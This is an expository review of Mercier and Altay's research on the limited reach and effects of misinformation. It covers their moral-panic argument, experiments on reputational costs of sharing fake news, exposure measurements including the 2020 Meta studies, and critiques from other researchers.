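# Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay's research on the limited reach of misinformation

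## What Mercier and Altay claim, and why they call the worry a moral panic

Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay are cognitive scientists who study how people decide what to believe and share. Since the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, governments, journalists and many academics have treated false information online as a threat to democracy and public health. Mercier and Altay think the threat is much smaller than these groups suggest, and that the evidence doesn't justify the level of public alarm.

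Mercier works at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. Altay did his doctorate under him from 2018 to 2021, then moved to the Reuters Institute at Oxford and, in 2023, to the University of Zurich. His CV, under the name Yesilaltay, lists their joint work, from a 2020 paper on why so few people share fake news to a 2026 commentary titled "Misinformation is a symptom". Altay did some of the most relevant work with other colleagues, especially Alberto Acerbi, who studies how ideas spread through populations. The underlying theory of human credulity is mostly Mercier's.

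Fake news means fabricated stories that imitate the form of news but not the way newsrooms produce it. Misinformation is broader and covers any false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Hardly anyone can measure misinformation in this broad sense, because nobody can check billions of posts one by one, so most studies of exposure use a source-level definition. Researchers take a list of outlets known to publish falsehoods repeatedly and count everything from those outlets, and nothing from anywhere else, as misinformation. The total therefore includes a correct football score on a hoax site but excludes a misleading front page in a respected newspaper or a politician's false claim on television. When such a study finds that misinformation is rare, this means that people seldom visit those outlets or see their content.

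### Open vigilance

The psychological part of the argument comes from Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which starts from a problem in evolutionary biology. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would lie whenever it served them, and listeners would on average lose by listening. Natural selection would then favour people who paid no attention, and speaking would become pointless too. Communication can last only if it benefits both sides, yet people communicate constantly, often about things the listener cannot see. Mercier infers that listeners must have evolved ways of protecting themselves from being deceived.

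Mercier calls these mechanisms open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any argument that comes with it, and keep track of who has proved competent and whose interests match their own. The vigilance is "open" because these checks also allow people to accept surprising claims that come from a good source or with a good argument. When a surprising claim has neither, he expects people to keep their existing beliefs and reject it. His theory therefore predicts that people err more by rejecting true information than by accepting false information. This is nearly the opposite of the popular view, and Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* contrasts his book with the many headlines about threats to democracy.

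Experimental evidence supports the prediction. *How do we assess news credibility?* (Fiedorek, 2025) reports that Jan Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 experiments with nearly 200,000 participants and found that people doubted true headlines more than they fell for false ones. But participants in such experiments know that their task is to judge headlines, and researchers pick the headlines, so the result may overstate how discerning people are when nobody has asked them to judge what they read.

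The evolutionary argument is also limited, because it implies only that listening must have benefited listeners on average, in the settings where the mechanisms evolved. Particular falsehoods can still get through, especially where someone can forge the cues that people rely on. Freethink mentions online scammers, who can easily assume a trustworthy identity. Only data about social media can settle whether social media in general defeat open vigilance.

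### Four claims that can fail separately

Mercier and Altay's position is easiest to assess in pieces:

- Few people share fake news, in part (their experiments suggest) because sharing it damages a person's reputation.
- Few people see much misinformation.
- The misinformation that people do see rarely changes their behaviour.
- Public worry is therefore out of proportion to the harm.

Many people may see misinformation even if few share it, because a few prolific sharers could fill everyone else's feeds. A falsehood that few people see could still have substantial effects if those people are ready to act on it. Harm is roughly exposure multiplied by effect, so it would be low if either were near zero, but moderate underestimates of both would compound. All of this uncertainty also applies to the claim that the worry is a moral panic.

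### The moral panic argument

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm. New media have set off many such panics. *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) mentions books, films, radio, television and video games. According to DW Akademie's *Disinformation*, Altay thinks fears about misinformation often resemble these earlier alarms.

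Their favourite example is Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*. After the 1938 broadcast, newspapers described mass hysteria over a Martian invasion, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic backing by estimating that a million Americans had believed it. The historian Brad Schwartz later re-examined the evidence and found that the audience was small, protest letters were relatively few and there were no reports of damage from a panic. The press and Cantril had exaggerated both the reach of the broadcast and the credulity of its listeners, and Altay sees the same mistake today.

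Attention to misinformation has surged. Clips mentioning "misinformation", "disinformation" or "fake news" in the Internet Archive's collection of television news rose from 3,428 in 2013 to 19,032 in 2022. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted academic papers with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other catalogue data, and found 118 for 2011 and 3,380 for 2023. They connect this literature with memory research from the time of the "Satanic panic", the American scare of the 1980s and 1990s about devil-worshippers abusing children, and draw parallels between the two periods. Growth in attention is as compatible with a real problem that people were slow to notice as with a panic, so the case for a moral panic has to show specific errors in the present alarm.

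Altay, Acerbi and Manon Berriche of Sciences Po in Paris supplied a list of six in 2023. Half of them concern how misinformation spreads:

- *Misinformation is just a social media problem.* Researchers study social media because the data are convenient. In May 2022 Google Scholar held 578 papers with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title, and seven with "fake news" and "television".
- *The internet is rife with misinformation.* Large counts need a denominator. The top 20 fake news stories on Facebook before the 2016 election drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments, which would be 0.042% of all such actions if each user had made just one a week.
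- *Falsehoods spread faster than the truth.* The famous study behind this belief compared stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. It left out the mass of news that nobody disputes, such as a royal wedding, much of which spreads very widely.

The other half of the misconceptions concern the effects of misinformation. One is that people believe everything they see on the internet, but they also share things to joke, vent or mock. Another is that large numbers of people hold false beliefs, which surveys can overstate. Luskin and colleagues examined 180 media surveys and found that over 90% offered no explicit "don't know" answer. In their own test, 25% of answers were wrong when the format encouraged guessing, compared with 16% when it discouraged guessing. Only 5% of respondents were both wrong and confident. During the pandemic, 4% of Americans in one survey reported drinking or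 gargling diluted bleach. A replication traced such answers to careless or mischievous respondents, who also reported having recently had a fatal heart attack.

The last claim Altay and his co-authors dispute is that misinformation strongly influences behaviour. They reply that it mostly reaches people who already agree with it. One study surveyed people before and after a rumour spread that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Belief in the rumour rose, almost entirely among those already disposed to dislike him, and intentions to vote for him did not measurably change. Altay told PsyPost, for *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, that people "are often too stubborn and fail to trust reliable sources enough".

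The corrections about denominators and survey wording are hard to dispute. But the first correction in the list could also support the worry about misinformation, because if television and politicians spread misinformation that researchers have barely measured, the total may be larger than estimates based on social media.

### Who worries, and why

The worry is widespread. Pew Research Center (2025) found that majorities in 24 of 25 countries called false information online a major threat; Israel, at 43%, was the exception. *Who is afraid of fake news?*, an analysis of 154,195 survey responses from 142 countries, found that 58.5% of regular internet users worry about misinformation, ranging from 31.2% in South Asia to 74.2% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Altay and Acerbi emphasize that study's finding that a country's level of fear was unrelated to how common misinformation was there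 or to its press freedom.

In a later study, *Who is concerned about online false news and why?*, Altay (2025) analysed 509,797 responses from 46 countries between 2018 and 2023. Concern was higher where press freedom and income per head were lower and corruption was worse. People in those countries also worried more about false news from their own government than from foreign ones. Their concern looks more like a fair reading of local conditions than panic. Concern held steady in most countries over the six years but has risen since. According to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026), an international survey found that average concern rose from 58% to 62% in one year, with increases in 43 of 48 countries.

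Altay and Acerbi tested five possible reasons why people worry about misinformation, in online surveys of 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States. The best predictor of worry was the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. They measured it by comparing respondents' confidence in their own ability to spot false news with their confidence in other people's. A wider gap went with greater worry, with correlations of .28 in Britain and .30 in the United States (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). This result came mainly from doubts about "people in general", as doubts about friends and family made no significant difference. Across the surveys, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable than themselves, and 18% thought the reverse.

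In a second pair of surveys, with 300 and 299 respondents, people who worried more about misinformation were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about it. Altay and Acerbi think this is one reason such headlines do well.

The correlations are modest, and all five factors together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in worry. Dislike of new technology predicted worry weakly in Britain and not at all in the United States, although the comparison with past media panics would lead one to expect a link. The correlations also can't support the "because" in the paper's title, since someone who has concluded on other grounds that misinformation is dangerous will naturally infer that somebody must be falling for it.

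Worrying about misinformation may itself do harm. *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* (2021), a survey of 2,474 Americans, linked lower satisfaction with democracy to the belief that misinformation sways others. In a follow-up study, summarised in Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett questioned about 670 Americans eight times around the 2020 election and compared each person's answers over time. When respondents came to see misinformation as more common, or as more persuasive to others, their satisfaction with American democracy fell. The link between perceived persuasiveness and satisfaction held for liberals and moderates but not for conservatives.

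A panel like this cannot rule out that unhappiness with democracy leads people to see misinformation everywhere, rather than the reverse. So in October 2022 the team ran an experiment with 2,177 people. Four groups saw infographics describing election misinformation as common or rare, and as persuasive or not; a fifth group saw nothing. Both groups who read that it was common ended up less satisfied with democracy than the fifth group. But so did those who read that it was rare and unpersuasive, and the difference was largest for them, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also rated their infographic as less credible than the others did, so they may have disbelieved it. Either way, the result casts doubt on Altay and Acerbi's suggestion to tell the public that misinformation is less widespread than people think, since the reassurance did no good in this experiment.

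### From a bias to a panic

Even if people do overrate the gullibility of others, misinformation could still be harmful. Most drivers think they drive better than average, and road accidents still kill people. The bias can help explain why many people worry about misinformation without showing that they are wrong to worry.

The third-person effect, people's tendency to rate themselves less vulnerable to misinformation than others, may not be a bias. Altay and Acerbi concede that some respondents who rate themselves this way are right, which is likelier than usual in their samples because the median participant had a bachelor's degree. To show that the pessimism is excessive, they have to go beyond their own surveys and cite research on how well people recognise fake news and how little of it they consume. The charge of moral panic therefore depends on the evidence about exposure and effects.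 If that evidence is sound, the third-person effect helps to explain why the alarm persists despite it.

Critics also object that the label "moral panic" dismisses reasonable concern. Harris (2024), in *Higher-order misinformation*, observes that the dispute has hardened into camps. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) counts the scholars who speak of moral panic among the "skeptics", who mostly share the institutions and politics of the alarmed experts they criticise. It distinguishes them from right-wing "challengers", who reject expert authority altogether. That distinction is easily lost in public argument. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, do not discuss the phrase "moral panic", but they warn that an all-or-nothing debate lets politicians dismiss misinformation as a rhetorical invention of their opponents. They add that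 low estimates of exposure depend on narrow definitions, and that a definition covering hyperpartisan content in mainstream outlets yields much larger effects. They would rather ask when and how misinformation does harm, and to whom. Their example is diaspora communities, whose home and host governments may both target them with falsehoods mixed into verifiable fact.

Altay and Acerbi grant that the fears are not wholly unfounded. They write that people worry most about powerful actors such as elected politicians, and that in many countries those actors do play a central role in spreading misinformation. They also accept that alarm is justified where misinformation is common. They apply the charge of panic to countries where misinformation is rare, which they take to include the Western democracies.

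## Experiments on why few people share fake news

People who invent news have an advantage over people who report it, because they can fill a story with threats, sex, disgust or famous names without being limited by facts. The most shared fake story on Facebook in 2018 was about a lottery winner arrested for dumping $200,000 worth of manure on a former boss's lawn. Yet only about one in ten Facebook users shared any fake news during the 2016 American election campaign. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) investigated why fake news isn't shared more widely when it is so easy to make attractive.

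Mercier and Altay argue that few people share fake news because it could hurt their epistemic reputation, meaning how reliable a source of information others take them to be. If audiences keep track of who has been accurate, as Mercier's theory of open vigilance predicts, a person or outlet that shares a fabrication risks losing their attention later. This risk can only deter people if trust is easier to lose than to regain. Otherwise a source could post the occasional fabrication and make up for it with accurate stories.

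The team tested the idea in four preregistered experiments, meaning they filed their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They recruited 3,656 Americans online, including 288 for a pretest of the materials, and analysed the answers of 3,183 in the experiments.

### What one fake story costs a source

In Experiment 1, each of 1,040 participants read politically neutral stories from a single source. The source was either an invented outlet, such as "MBI news", or a Facebook acquaintance called Charlie or Skyler. One group read three real stories and another read three fake ones. Two others read three stories of one kind followed by one of the opposite kind. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future. The researchers combined the two ratings into one trust score.

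A source that added a fake story to three real ones scored 0.98 points lower than a source with only three real stories. Adding a real story to three fake ones raised the score by 0.30. The pattern was nearly identical whether the source was an outlet or an acquaintance.

Experiment 2 repeated the test with political stories, because readers might forgive a falsehood that helps their own party. It had 1,532 participants and used only invented outlets. A story counted as congruent if it favoured the participant's preferred party.

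| Type of story | Trust lost by adding one fake story to three real ones | Trust gained by adding one real story to three fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Politically congruent | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Politically incongruent | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Participants punished a source for a fake story about equally whichever side the story favoured. But when an unreliable source published a true story, they gave the source almost no credit if the story suited the other party. This fits Mercier's view that political bias comes more from rejecting unwelcome information than from uncritically accepting welcome information.

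The researchers also compared these scores with Americans' ratings of real outlets from an earlier study. Sources with only real stories were trusted about as much as mainstream media such as the *New York Times*. Sources with only fake stories ranked with "junk media", a category that included Breitbart. Sources with one fake story in four fell below the mainstream average, while those with one real story in four still ranked as junk.

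One fake story in four is a high proportion, however, and the experiments didn't test how much a single fabrication would hurt the reputation of someone whose friends have seen hundreds of their harmless posts. Participants also judged an unfamiliar source immediately after reading its stories, with nothing else competing for their attention. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, lists information overload, reposting and anonymous sources among the features of online life that change the reputational incentives to be truthful. Someone scrolling through a crowded feed may not remember who posted what, and a person who reposted a story can disown it more easily than one who wrote it.

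The penalty extends to real public figures, at least when someone points out the falsehood. In *The Reputational Penalty*, Ausubel, Davies and Porter (2025) ran three studies on abortion, a topic that sharply divides Americans. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and worsened their opinion of the politicians who had spread the misinformation.

### How much people want to be paid

Harm to their reputation can explain why people refrain from sharing fake news only if they anticipate it. In Experiment 3, Altay and his co-authors asked 469 social media users how much they would have to be paid for 12 fake stories to be shared with their contacts. In half of the design, the story would come from the participant's own account, and in the other half it would come from an anonymous account. Participants could answer $0, $10, $100 or "$1000 or more".

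About two thirds of participants wanted at least $10 to share a fake story: 66% on average for politically neutral stories, 65% for politically congruent ones and 71% for politically incongruent ones. They also asked for more to share a story from their own account. The 9.3% who would share every fake story for free from their own account gave 37.4% of all the "$0" answers in that condition.

Experiment 4 added real news. Its 142 participants said how much money, if any, they would want for sharing each of 20 stories about COVID-19, half of them true. On average, 71.1% wanted money to share a fake story and 56.5% wanted money to share a real one. Most of the reluctance to share fake stories therefore reflects a general reluctance to post news, while the stories being fake raises the share of people who want money by about 15 percentage points.

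The comparison between accounts isolates reputation better, because the participant's contacts would see the story either way. People put a higher price on sharing fake stories from their own account than from someone else's. The choice of account had no significant effect for real stories, and the difference between these two effects was itself significant. This is the paper's best evidence that people fear for their reputation. However, participants would do the sharing themselves in only one of the conditions, so guilt could produce the same result as fear of being judged. The sample was also small, and all the stories concerned the pandemic.

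The payments were also hypothetical. Hypothetical answers can differ greatly from behaviour, as *Who shares fake news on social media?* found in sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents read a fake article about vaccines and infertility, and 52.1% said they would share it on Facebook, but 13.8% did when given the chance moments later. That gap fits the claim that few people share fake news, but it also means that stated prices are a poor guide to how strongly reputation restrains people. Altay and his co-authors call their interpretation tentative for this reason and recommend studying real sharing decisions.

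### Whether the audience notices

Sharing a fabricated story doesn't hurt the sharer's reputation if the audience believes it, and may even make the sharer look well informed. The 2020 experiments avoided this problem by using fake stories that people in a pretest had found much less accurate than the real ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether audiences can usually tell fake stories from real ones.

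*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), the analysis of headline experiments mentioned earlier, pooled 303 results from 40 countries and used two measures. Discernment is the percentage of true headlines people accept minus the percentage of false ones they accept. Scepticism bias is the percentage of true headlines they wrongly reject minus the percentage of false ones they wrongly accept. If people accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, they also reject 50% of the true ones, so both measures equal 30 points.

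Discernment was high, with participants rating true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. This is conventionally a large effect, and 298 of the 303 results were in the same direction. The scepticism bias was smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations, and less consistent, appearing in 203 results. Among the roughly 42,000 people for whom the researchers had individual answers, 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news and 59% showed a scepticism bias.

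Participants told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether the headlines favoured their own side or the other. But they were much more inclined to doubt headlines that favoured the other side, whether true or false. They showed no significant bias towards either doubt or belief for headlines that favoured their own side.

These averages depend heavily on which headlines researchers choose. Nearly all the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick claims that are clearly false. Three papers collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared. In those papers, which had 10,170 American participants, Pfänder and Altay found weaker discernment and a bias towards believing false news rather than doubting true news. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* found that people judged claims they had already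 seen to be more accurate, and were more willing to share them.

The reputational explanation works well for blatant fabrications, the kind of fake news that Altay, Hacquin and Mercier tested. It is much weaker for misleading stories that an audience finds plausible, because people don't damage their reputations by sharing something their friends believe.

### Why some people share anyway

The simplest reason people share fake news is that they believe it. But people also share news they doubt, and Altay and Mercier explain some of these cases by what they call "interestingness-if-true". A report that North Korea has opened its doors to Christianity is probably false, but it would be remarkable if true, so even a small chance that it is true may make it worth sharing.

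In 2021, Altay, Emma de Araujo and Mercier ran three experiments in which 904 people rated how accurate news stories were, how interesting they would be if true, and how willing they were to share them. Participants rated fake stories as less accurate than true ones but more interesting if true. They were more willing to share stories that they rated higher on either measure, though overall they still preferred to share true stories. The finding helps explain how someone can doubt a story and still share it without meaning to deceive anyone.

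Even people who care a lot about accuracy sometimes share information they doubt. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter and found that 24% were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they had shared information they were unsure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion, 37% that it seemed interesting and 12% that it was entertaining. Asking friends whether something is true or sharing an obvious joke carries little reputational risk.

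Strong partisans may share fake news because they value approval from their own side more than a reputation for accuracy. Anger can also outweigh concern for reputation. According to PsyPost's *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds*, misinformation provokes more outrage than trustworthy news, and outraged people are more likely to share a story because it matches their group's beliefs, sometimes before reading it.

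People who post anonymously don't risk their reputations by sharing fake news. Altay and his co-authors note that the Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories began to flourish on anonymous platforms such as 4chan. They suggest that such stories can move to ordinary social media once they seem popular enough for people to share under their own names.

### The habit account

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that the heaviest sharers mostly act out of habit, whereas the explanations above all assume that people weigh up what they share. Likes and comments reward people for posting things that attract attention. After enough repetition, seeing a headline with a share button beneath it prompts them to share it, with hardly any thought about whether the story is true.

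In four studies, 2,476 people chose which of 16 headlines they would share on a simulated Facebook page. A questionnaire measured habit with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". In the first study, the researchers estimated that people with strong habits would share 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. Across the studies, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false headlines shared. Strongly habitual sharers were also more willing than others to share headlines that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win their own side's approval.

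The last study used rewards to try to build a habit. Over 80 trials, some participants earned points for sharing true headlines and for not sharing false ones. After the rewards stopped, they shared 66% of new true headlines and 24% of false ones. An unrewarded group shared 40% of the true headlines and the same 24% of the false ones. The training increased sharing of true headlines without reducing sharing of false ones or changing participants' stated goals.

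The claim that habitual sharers are poor at separating true from false has weaker support. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025) reanalysed the second study and found that its "weak habit" group had a score below the lowest possible, so nobody in the sample could have belonged to it. The statistical method could also make people seem to differ in discernment when they differed only in how much they shared. Suppose one person shares five of eight true headlines and four of eight false ones, and another shares two true and one false. Each has made nine good decisions out of 16, counting every true headline shared and every false one not shared. Yet the original method would rate the person who shared less as more discerning.

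When the reviewers simply counted good decisions, the gap between the lowest and highest possible habit scores shrank to 3.6 percentage points but remained statistically significant. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious the problems are and replied that they had replicated the result many times, including in later studies with attention checks.

Much of the habit account holds despite the criticism, because people who share a lot of everything will also share a lot of fake news. That is compatible with concern for reputation restraining the majority. The two accounts conflict over the prolific minority, because concern for reputation can't restrain these people if they share without thinking. Even so, Ceylan and Wood (2026) propose a reputational remedy in *From likes to trusts*. They want platforms to add a "Trust" button so that users can reward accurate posts, which would give people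 public credit for being reliable.

### When concern for reputation spreads fake news

Caring about their image doesn't always lead people to share true stories over fake ones. In *Information Sharing with Social Image Concerns and the Spread of Fake News*, Sisak and Denter (2024) built a mathematical model of a sender who receives a story and decides whether to share it. Everyone can see the headline, but only people of high ability can easily check whether the story is genuine. The sender wants either to look able or to show a worldview.

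Suppose senders want to look able. Those who can check stories share only the ones that are both surprising and genuine, so sharing becomes a mark of ability. Senders who can't check look as if they have nothing to offer if they stay silent, but they can look clever by sharing, unless the story turns out to be fake. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone, they sometimes share surprising stories and sometimes stay silent. If fabricated stories are surprising more often than genuine ones, people can end up sharing a larger proportion of the fabricated stories than of the genuine ones. Some receivers must also check what they get, because otherwise sharing would reveal nothing about ability.

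If senders want to display a worldview, people with strong beliefs share headlines that match those beliefs, while moderates don't share. Nobody then has to read past the headline, and fake news does best when it confirms what the audience already thinks.

Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, tracked 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over time and found signs of this second kind of pressure. According to Florida Tech's *Fake News*, users who shared stories from fake news sources distanced themselves from users who did not. In such circles, people who don't share these stories risk losing social ties. The 2020 experiments could not detect this pressure because they measured trust in a source of information rather than acceptance by a group.

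In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues estimated how much these motives affect actual sharing. During the 2022 American midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and invited them to retweet one. People were much more likely to pick a tweet they thought accurate, and more likely to pick one that suited their politics. The researchers attribute the effect of accuracy to concern for reputation, although a simple preference for honesty would produce the same results.

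Briefly reminding people that false news circulates on social media reduced the share who retweeted a false tweet by 11.5 percentage points and increased the share who retweeted a true one by 8.1 points. Changes in what people believed about the tweets explained almost none of this effect. The researchers estimate that the reminder worked mainly by making people care more about their reputation when deciding whether to retweet, which supports Altay and Mercier's account.

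Without any reminder, however, 28% of participants retweeted a false tweet, nearly as many as the 30% who retweeted a true one. Far fewer Facebook users, one in ten, shared any fake news during the whole 2016 campaign. One reason may be that ordinary users seldom come across fake news, whereas the experimenters showed every participant two false tweets and asked for a choice.

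## How much misinformation people see, and whether it changes them

Few people share fake news, and in one study of Twitter, even the most prolific sharers reached only a small minority of voters. Sahar Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied 664,391 registered American voters on the platform during the 2020 election. According to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, posted 80% of the fake news shared by the sample. These "supersharers" reached around 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter.

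### How researchers measure exposure

Surveys are a poor measure of how much misinformation people see, because respondents can't report what they failed to recognise. Many researchers therefore use digital records. In some studies, volunteers let software record the web pages they open, and in others a platform supplies logs of the posts it displayed. The researchers match these records against a list of unreliable sources, so most exposure figures use the source-level definition of misinformation. Browsing records cover many websites but miss headlines that people see in an app without clicking. Platform logs include those headlines, but they cover only one company's products and are available only if it cooperates.

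The share of misinformation also depends on what it is measured against. Mercier and Altay long relied on an estimate that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' whole media diet, most of which isn't news. *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (Altay, 2026) puts the share of online news that comes from unreliable sources at between 0.7% and 6% in Europe and the United States. The figures are compatible. *Are we fighting misinformation the wrong way?*, Angelo's Philippine newspaper column on Altay's review, points out that people spend only about 5% of their online time on news. If misinformation is 0.15% of the total, it is therefore about 3% of the news, which falls within Altay's range. So does the 5% that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assumed in a 2022 simulation.

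These are older estimates, and exposure changes over time. Using browsing records, Moore and Dahlke (2023) found that Americans were less exposed to untrustworthy websites around the 2020 election than an earlier study had found for 2016, even though Moore and Dahlke used a list of such sites more than three times as long. Older adults and conservatives were still the most likely to visit them.

Most of this research concerns politics. Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) studied health instead in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, linking survey answers to the browsing and YouTube records of 1,059 American adults. Exposure was limited overall but rose with age, and the amount of health content people looked at didn't fully explain the rise. Older adults watched less on YouTube, but a larger share of it came from low-credibility sources. People who believed false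 health claims or read low-credibility political news were more likely to come across low-credibility health content. In remarks reported by HealthDay (2026), Lyons singled out older consumers of right-leaning partisan news and said he wouldn't necessarily have predicted that pattern for health.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

The largest measurement comes from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), one of a series of studies that outside academics conducted with Meta, which owns both platforms. The study covers what all active American adults saw in their feeds, across 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. A source counted as untrustworthy once Meta's outside fact-checkers had found it posting falsehoods twice.

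Content from untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of the median user's feed on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But exposure was very uneven. On Facebook, 23% of users received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content, and on Instagram, 11% of users received a similar proportion. On average, the 23% saw about 13 times as much of it as other Facebook users. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, nearly six million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

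In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues described exposure to misinformation as concentrated among "a narrow fringe" of people strongly motivated to seek it out. The top 2.5% may fit that description, but the 23% amount to 53 million accounts, too many to call a narrow fringe. Mercier and Altay's claim that few people see much misinformation therefore holds for the typical user, but tens of millions see a good deal more.

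The team also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 users who agreed to take part. For three months around the election, the team filtered posts from untrustworthy sources out of the feeds of a randomly chosen half, which cut their exposure to such posts by roughly 70%. On each platform the team measured ten outcomes, including trust in the media, political polarisation, belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. None changed measurably, even among the people who had previously seen the most untrustworthy content, although the estimates for this group were less precise.

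This is what Mercier and Altay would expect if misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-wrote the study, gives the same explanation in a University of Warsaw article, saying that people who encounter this content already have strong views and may seek out material that supports them. Earlier experiments in the Meta series also found that attitudes barely changed when researchers switched users to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or paid people to stay off the platforms. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

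The null result has several limits, most of which Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, sets out in an article for UTS, the University of Technology Sydney:

- **Undetected falsehoods counted as trustworthy.** The fact-checkers published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched such verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million pieces of content during the year, but a source that escaped this process passed as reliable.
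- **Meta had already cleaned up ordinary feeds.** From around early November it ran 63 emergency election measures for all users. A re-analysis of a companion study estimates that these cut untrustworthy content by around 24%. The experiment therefore compared a cleaner feed with one that was already cleaner than usual.
- **The dose was small.** The filter removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Three months is also a short time in which to change political attitudes that took decades to form.
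- **Participants were volunteers**, who may differ from other users.

Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and the measurements relied on Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

The exposure figures also predate April 2025, when Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. Bergeron-Boutin and his co-authors warn that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". Meta now relies on Community Notes, which are corrections that users write. These reduce resharing, but they typically appear after a post has gone viral.

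Scientific Inquirer's *Cutting Facebook and Instagram Users' Exposure to Dubious Sources by 70%* (2026) quotes Bergeron-Boutin warning that the results don't mean "misinformation is no big deal". His co-author Brendan Nyhan worries less about the average person than about what misinformation might inspire its heavy consumers to do. An average over thousands of people could easily miss a handful who turn violent.

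An experiment on individual users also can't detect changes in what everyone else posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking systems which messages spread furthest, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Filtering the feeds of about 8,000 people doesn't change those incentives.

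### Misleading stories that fact-checkers did not flag

Counting only sources known for misinformation leaves out misleading stories in reputable outlets. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much this omission matters in a 2024 *Science* paper about COVID-19 vaccines. They defined a story's total impact as its views multiplied by its effect per view.

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports randomised experiments that measured the effect per view. A total of 18,725 survey participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.

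The team then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook between January and March 2021. They weighted each prediction by the link's views and worked out the combined effect on roughly 233 million American users. CIDRAP's *Study* reports these results:

| | Flagged as false by fact-checkers | Vaccine-sceptical but not flagged |
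|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in intention to vaccinate, per Facebook user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

Unflagged stories had about 46 times the total impact of flagged falsehoods (2.28 divided by 0.05), which is the paper's headline figure. The AAAS press release calls the unflagged stories "46 times more effective", which is misleading, since a flagged story did more damage each time someone saw it. The unflagged stories had a larger total impact only because they were seen more often, and they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

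The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The death was real, but the headline implied, without evidence, that the vaccine had caused it. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the story drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged content combined. A study using a list of unreliable sites would have counted the story as reliable news. Domains with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of all views in the dataset.

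The size of the effect is less certain than the difference in reach. Survey participants reported what they intended to do, and the researchers had to extrapolate from 130 headlines to 13,206 links. People probably also pay more attention to a headline in a survey than in a crowded feed. In an exploratory analysis, the team estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

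These estimates are compatible with the null result from the Meta experiment, because an effect of 0.05 percentage points is far too small to detect with 16,000 people. It could still matter across a whole country. If a one-point change in intention changed the chance of getting vaccinated by one percentage point, an effect of 0.05 points across 233 million users would change whether about 117,000 people got vaccinated.

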